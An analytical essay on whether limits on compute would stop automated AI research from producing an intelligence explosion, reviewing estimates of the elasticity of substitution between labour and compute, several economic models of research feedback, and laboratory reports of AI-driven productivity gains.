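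Here *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is research labour, γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the *elasticity of substitution*. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ per cent more compute per researcher. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the form that Douglas and Verstyuk fitted to five decades of AI research.

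Suppose that the two weights are equal and that compute, labour and output all start at 1. Labour then rises a hundredfold while compute stays the same:

- If σ = 0.5, output is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98.
- If σ = 1, output is √(1 × 100) = 10.
- If σ = 2, output is (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)² = 30.25.

In the first case, even unlimited labour can only double output, because the half of the sum that comes from compute never shrinks. In the other two cases, adding labour can increase output without limit. In all three, multiplying both inputs by a hundred multiplies output by a hundred.

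Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies for an explosion. They assume that the quality of methods, *A*, improves at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the pace of new ones, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. Once AI can replace researchers, better methods also increase labour, because the same machines can run more copies. Progress then keeps accelerating under these conditions:

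| Elasticity | Condition | Left-hand side if φ = 0.3, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.7 |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.3 |

With these invented values, an explosion happens only if labour and compute are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 fairly implausible, because it would let a fixed number of human researchers produce an explosion without AI. The condition for substitutes is much easier to meet. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) states it as a return to research above 1, and cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three subfields of AI.

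These conditions concern the long run. Even if σ is below 1, a large increase in AI labour could speed up research considerably before it approached the ceiling.

### One set of data and two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of four laboratories between 2014 and 2024: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated each laboratory's staff, average pay, research compute and price of compute, which gave them 27 yearly observations. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, compute per employee rose much more than proportionally. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

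But this calculation assumes that an operation was as useful for research in 2024 as in 2014. As models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation with a different input, the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models. This time they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

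An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a laboratory responds by using 1,000 times as much of it per employee. Since 1,000 = 10³, σ appears to be 3. Now suppose the largest models also take 1,000 times as many operations to train. The laboratory can then run only as many near-frontier experiments per employee as before, and each costs 100 times as much relative to wages. It runs them despite the higher price, as if its staff could not work without them, so σ appears to be 0.

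The data are not enough to determine which input is right, and they are particularly weak for the second. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each laboratory's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of its training compute. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the second version's excellent fit means little. Whitfill and Wu based the fraction on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, but Epoch AI's breakdown for that year suggests that research used about nine times as much compute as the final training runs. The estimates would not change if the fraction were wrong by a constant factor, but a ratio that changed over the decade could make them badly wrong.

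The first result, 2.58, is also sensitive to the choice of years and compute prices. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe all the results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 would make compute and staff complements rather than substitutes. Laboratories may also have bought more compute because scaling laws led them to build larger models, not because compute had become cheaper relative to staff. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for such problems by using local wages, which hardly changed either result.

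The dispute depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Gundlach's evidence that the most valuable methods save more compute at larger scales is a reason to doubt that small experiments are enough. But researchers can run a series of small tests and project the trend, as Hoffmann's team did before training Chinchilla.

### Davidson's case for a late limit

Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note he described as rough, that the ceiling set by compute might be very high even if labour and compute are complements. He was replying to Epoch AI, which had used an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI thought an elasticity that low would end an explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

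Small differences in σ matter enormously once labour becomes very plentiful. With equal weights and fixed compute, the formula gives these increases in the pace of research:

| σ | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |

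Economists' estimates for other industries mostly imply a ceiling on the speed-up of between 2 and 100 times. Davidson thought the elasticity in AI research was probably between 0.83 and 1, so compute would hold back an explosion only in its later stages. The table supports him for a hundredfold increase in labour, where elasticities in that range give speed-ups of 6 to 10 times. He also claimed that the differences stay small until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high, because at a thousandfold increase an elasticity of 1 already gives three times the speed-up that 0.83 does.

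Davidson also argued that the economic estimates are weak evidence about an explosion. They usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by only about a factor of two, and nobody has tested the formula over the many orders of magnitude an explosion would involve. The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, presumably because companies need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. Davidson thought fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

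The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Davidson cited a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its typical one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that specialists think researchers with better judgement could make much faster progress on the same machines.

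A more technical argument is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. A method that halves the compute for a given experiment lets a laboratory run twice as many, so better methods would increase both inputs. This doesn't help if useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, because the same saving lets the laboratory train a larger model, which then requires larger experiments.

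Davidson replied that the world had been able to run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments over the previous decade, because the largest training runs had grown faster than the supply of AI compute. He argued that progress in methods should have slowed if such experiments were essential. That is a good point about the world as a whole, but each leading laboratory may have spent more to keep running as many large experiments as before.

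He also thought that an explosion would need only one route to better AI that avoided the compute limit. Researchers might find better training data, or better software for directing a finished model, without many large experiments. For example, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 almost fivefold by changing how it ran the model. But such a route would have to keep producing improvements to sustain an explosion, and improvements to one finished model may soon run out.

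His conclusion depends most on his judgement that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is somewhat implausible. He formed this judgement by considering what abundant labour could do and by talking to AI researchers. He acknowledged that someone who thinks large experiments are indispensable could accept a low ceiling. He estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute would at some point grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

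### Slower researchers and much smaller computers

Two thought experiments make a low ceiling look odd. The first involves an AI company with all its present machines but only one researcher, who has ordinary ability and thinks at a tenth of the normal speed. Applied to that company, the formula with σ = 0.71 implies that unlimited labour could make research only six times faster. Real laboratories work far more than six times faster than that company would. The second involves a company with its present staff but only an abacus to calculate on. There, the formula implies that modern chips could make research at most six times faster.

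Defenders of the formula can reply that the ceiling of six applies only when both inputs matter equally at the start. In the first company, a second researcher would be very valuable and another chip almost worthless. In the second, the staff couldn't work until the company bought a computer. Real laboratories spend heavily on both people and chips, so equal weights are a reasonable assumption.

The history of AI is harder to reconcile with a low elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. By one rough count, compute for AI experiments grew by eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, while research labour grew by three or four. If the two start with equal weights and σ = 0.71, multiplying compute by 10^8 and labour by 10^3 reduces the effect of an extra 1 per cent of compute on research output from 0.5 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. A company that allocated its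 research budget sensibly would by now spend only about 1 per cent of it on compute, but laboratories spend enormous sums on compute.

A low elasticity is consistent with the history if one counts near-frontier experiments instead of operations. The number of such experiments has not grown by anywhere near eight orders of magnitude, and a laboratory would have to spend more on compute every year just to keep it steady. The same change in measure switched Whitfill and Wu's result from substitutes to complements. That fit with the history doesn't show that researchers need experiments of that size.

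Suppose a company had OpenAI's computers, but its staff thought ten times more slowly and the best of them was only as good as OpenAI's typical employee. It would surely progress much more slowly, perhaps by a factor of ten. It would be a strange coincidence if faster and better thinking helped up to the level of today's researchers and then stopped helping.

The coincidence is possible if the slow company has more compute than it can use, whereas today's researchers have just begun to run short. But the slow company could probably use its spare machines for automated searches or for running every experiment at full size. Natural selection, for example, got results from trials without any thought. The slow company is therefore a good reason to expect some gain from faster researchers, but it gives little idea whether that gain would be tenfold or a thousandfold.

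### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues took a different approach in September 2026. Instead of choosing a value of σ, they asked how much each improvement in AI has actually added to research. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. It occurs when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

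1. *The return to research.* Methods have recently become about three times as efficient each year, and research effort has also roughly tripled. They therefore set this at 1.
2. *The effect of more capable AI on research effort.* They had almost no direct evidence for this number.
3. *The effect of better methods on capability.* On Epoch AI's capability index, they put it at about 6.5.

The acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 per cent (1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, the switch to Opus 4.8 would have had to make the company's research about 15 per cent more productive.

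Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the productivity gain per point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and by April 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. That is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

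They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and even if it were accurate, it would overstate the effect on research, because staff are only one input. In a wider survey by the evaluation organisation METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains would come to only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

The threshold is uncertain too. If methods now improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho estimated in 2026, and research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold then falls to about 7 per cent, and Anthropic's 9 per cent would exceed it. But research effort may well be growing faster than before, which would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, but the margin is too small to be reassuring.

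They also expect acceleration to come in spurts, because AI helps with some parts of research much more than others. If training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI cuts one of them to a hundredth of that, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Research seems to take off for a while, but the gain stops at a factor of two unless AI also improves the other process. A spurt might also make AI better only at tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, and not at most other work.

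The supply of compute may not stay fixed for long, either. Laboratories earn more money from more capable models and use it to buy more chips. This feedback could relieve a shortage of compute, though much more slowly than software can change.

### Machines for the AI researchers themselves

AI labour also needs compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Compute could therefore limit automated research even if experiments needed none.

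In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled this limit by separating *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. In earlier models, enough copies of a weak AI could replace any researcher. Tadepalli considered this as implausible as replacing a famous AI researcher with many first-year students.

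In his model, research tasks complement each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so the tasks that only people can do limit overall productivity. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour makes research at most about six times as productive. If it can do nine-tenths of them, the limit is about 370 times. But greater capability alone only spreads the same machines over more tasks. A laboratory also needs greater efficiency, so that it can run more AI researchers on its existing chips. An explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, because extra progress in one cannot make up for too little in the other.

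Tadepalli measured each as a return to research, which again has to exceed 1. For efficiency, he divided its estimated growth of 0.92 a year by the growth in research staff, 0.86 (both on a logarithmic scale, where 0.69 is a doubling). The result is 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Tadepalli measured capability by METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He inferred from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work it could not do before. After subtracting the progress that came from larger training runs, he estimated the return at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

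He then drew the uncertain numbers at random 200,000 times, and an explosion followed in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of draws, so the limit was usually the number of AI researchers the machines could run, not the range of tasks they could do.

The efficiency estimate depends heavily on the evidence used. One of his four sources is the part of the progress Gundlach measured that saves the same proportion of compute at any scale. This part grew by only 0.09 a year, which alone would give a return of about 0.1. That figure is probably too low, since laboratories with very large computers can also benefit from new methods that work only at large scale. Price data for open models suggest growth of 1.17 a year, but they cover a short period and few models.

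The model's most important omission for the dispute about compute is experiments. Tadepalli acknowledges that compute for experiments could be one of the biggest obstacles to an explosion. His results show whether a laboratory could supply enough AI labour, but the AI researchers might still have to wait for compute to test their ideas.

### If compute sets the pace

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) made the opposite simplification by assuming that progress in methods depends only on compute for experiments, which rules out a software explosion. In the paper's model, more training compute lengthens the time horizon directly, and more experimental compute lengthens it by producing better methods. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate.

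With their estimates, the horizon is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.89. If compute quadruples every year, the horizon grows about 3.4-fold, but if it only doubles, the horizon grows about 1.8-fold. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. When they added human researchers to the model and left the growth in researcher numbers unchanged, the same slowdown in compute still reduced the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent.

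They applied this to OpenAI's forecast of its spending, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. Under that forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80 per cent of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests.

To check part of the model, they compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 that used the same methods but different amounts of training compute. The horizon grew with compute along a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, over about four orders of magnitude. This supports the claim that training compute lengthens the horizon, but it doesn't test the assumption that experiments alone produce better methods. The historical record doesn't test it either, because compute, staff and time horizons all grew quickly in the same years. A real slowdown in compute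 would be a much better test, but spending had not slowed by late 2026.

### What the laboratories report

Laboratories now publish measures of how much of their research AI does. Anthropic divided its model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated each one. By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It published only the totals, so Tadepalli could not use the individual tasks in his calculations.

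Other measures have risen too. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its researchers' decisions about what to do next with those its models would have made. The models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because a laboratory can write eight times as much code without having eight times as many good ideas. Choosing the next step is much closer to the skill laboratories need when they have more proposed experiments than their computers can run.

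The pace of AI progress has not doubled in a sustained way to match these figures. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has kept rising at about 14 points a year. METR's time horizon has grown about 1.5 times as fast since 2023 as it did over 2019 to 2025 as a whole, but much of that faster growth came before AI was clearly making researchers more productive.

Even if labour and compute are strong complements, a large increase in the effectiveness of research labour should produce a noticeable gain. Suppose that labour has become four times as effective, with compute fixed and the two weighted equally in the production function. Research then goes 1.6 times as fast if σ is 0.5, twice as fast if it is 1, and 2.25 times as fast if it is 2. If methods had been improving threefold a year, the capability index should rise by an extra 4 to 9 points a year. No such gain has appeared so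 far, which suggests that the reported productivity gains are exaggerated or too recent to have affected released models, at least as much as it suggests a shortage of compute.

The three speeds are also too close together to infer σ from the pace of progress, because the theories' predictions differ sharply only when labour grows a hundredfold or more. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* accordingly calls the evidence on compute mixed, and says that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

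### An experiment to settle the elasticity

Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring σ directly by randomly assigning a laboratory's teams different amounts of labour and compute, though they acknowledge that this would be expensive. Some teams would keep their usual resources, while others would get ten times the labour, ten times the compute, or ten times both. With labour and compute weighted equally, ten times the labour alone should raise output by a factor of 1.8 if σ is 0.5, 3.2 if it is 1, and 4.3 if it is 2.

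The teams that receive more of both labour and compute are needed to separate two possible explanations. If ten times the labour achieves little, the team may be short of compute, or the extra researchers may be duplicating each other's work. Extra compute would fix only the shortage, so if teams with ten times both inputs produced only five times as much, duplication would explain at least part of the disappointing result.

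The laboratory would also have to measure output by how much compute each team's methods save in a full-sized training run, because counting papers or successful small tests would reward methods that stop working in larger models. It could test which of Whitfill and Wu's two versions is right by giving some teams the same total compute but forbidding large individual experiments. If those teams did just as well, researchers could learn enough from small experiments, and the number of near-frontier runs would not be a serious limit.

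Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of people to reduce the cost. This would also make it practical to test a hundredfold increase, at which the elasticities in Davidson's range begin to give clearly different results. The experiment would have to run long enough for teams to reorganise, since in the first few weeks they might not yet know how to use a hundred times the labour. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be useful for small changes but less so for large ones, because no manager has yet run a laboratory in which labour was almost free.
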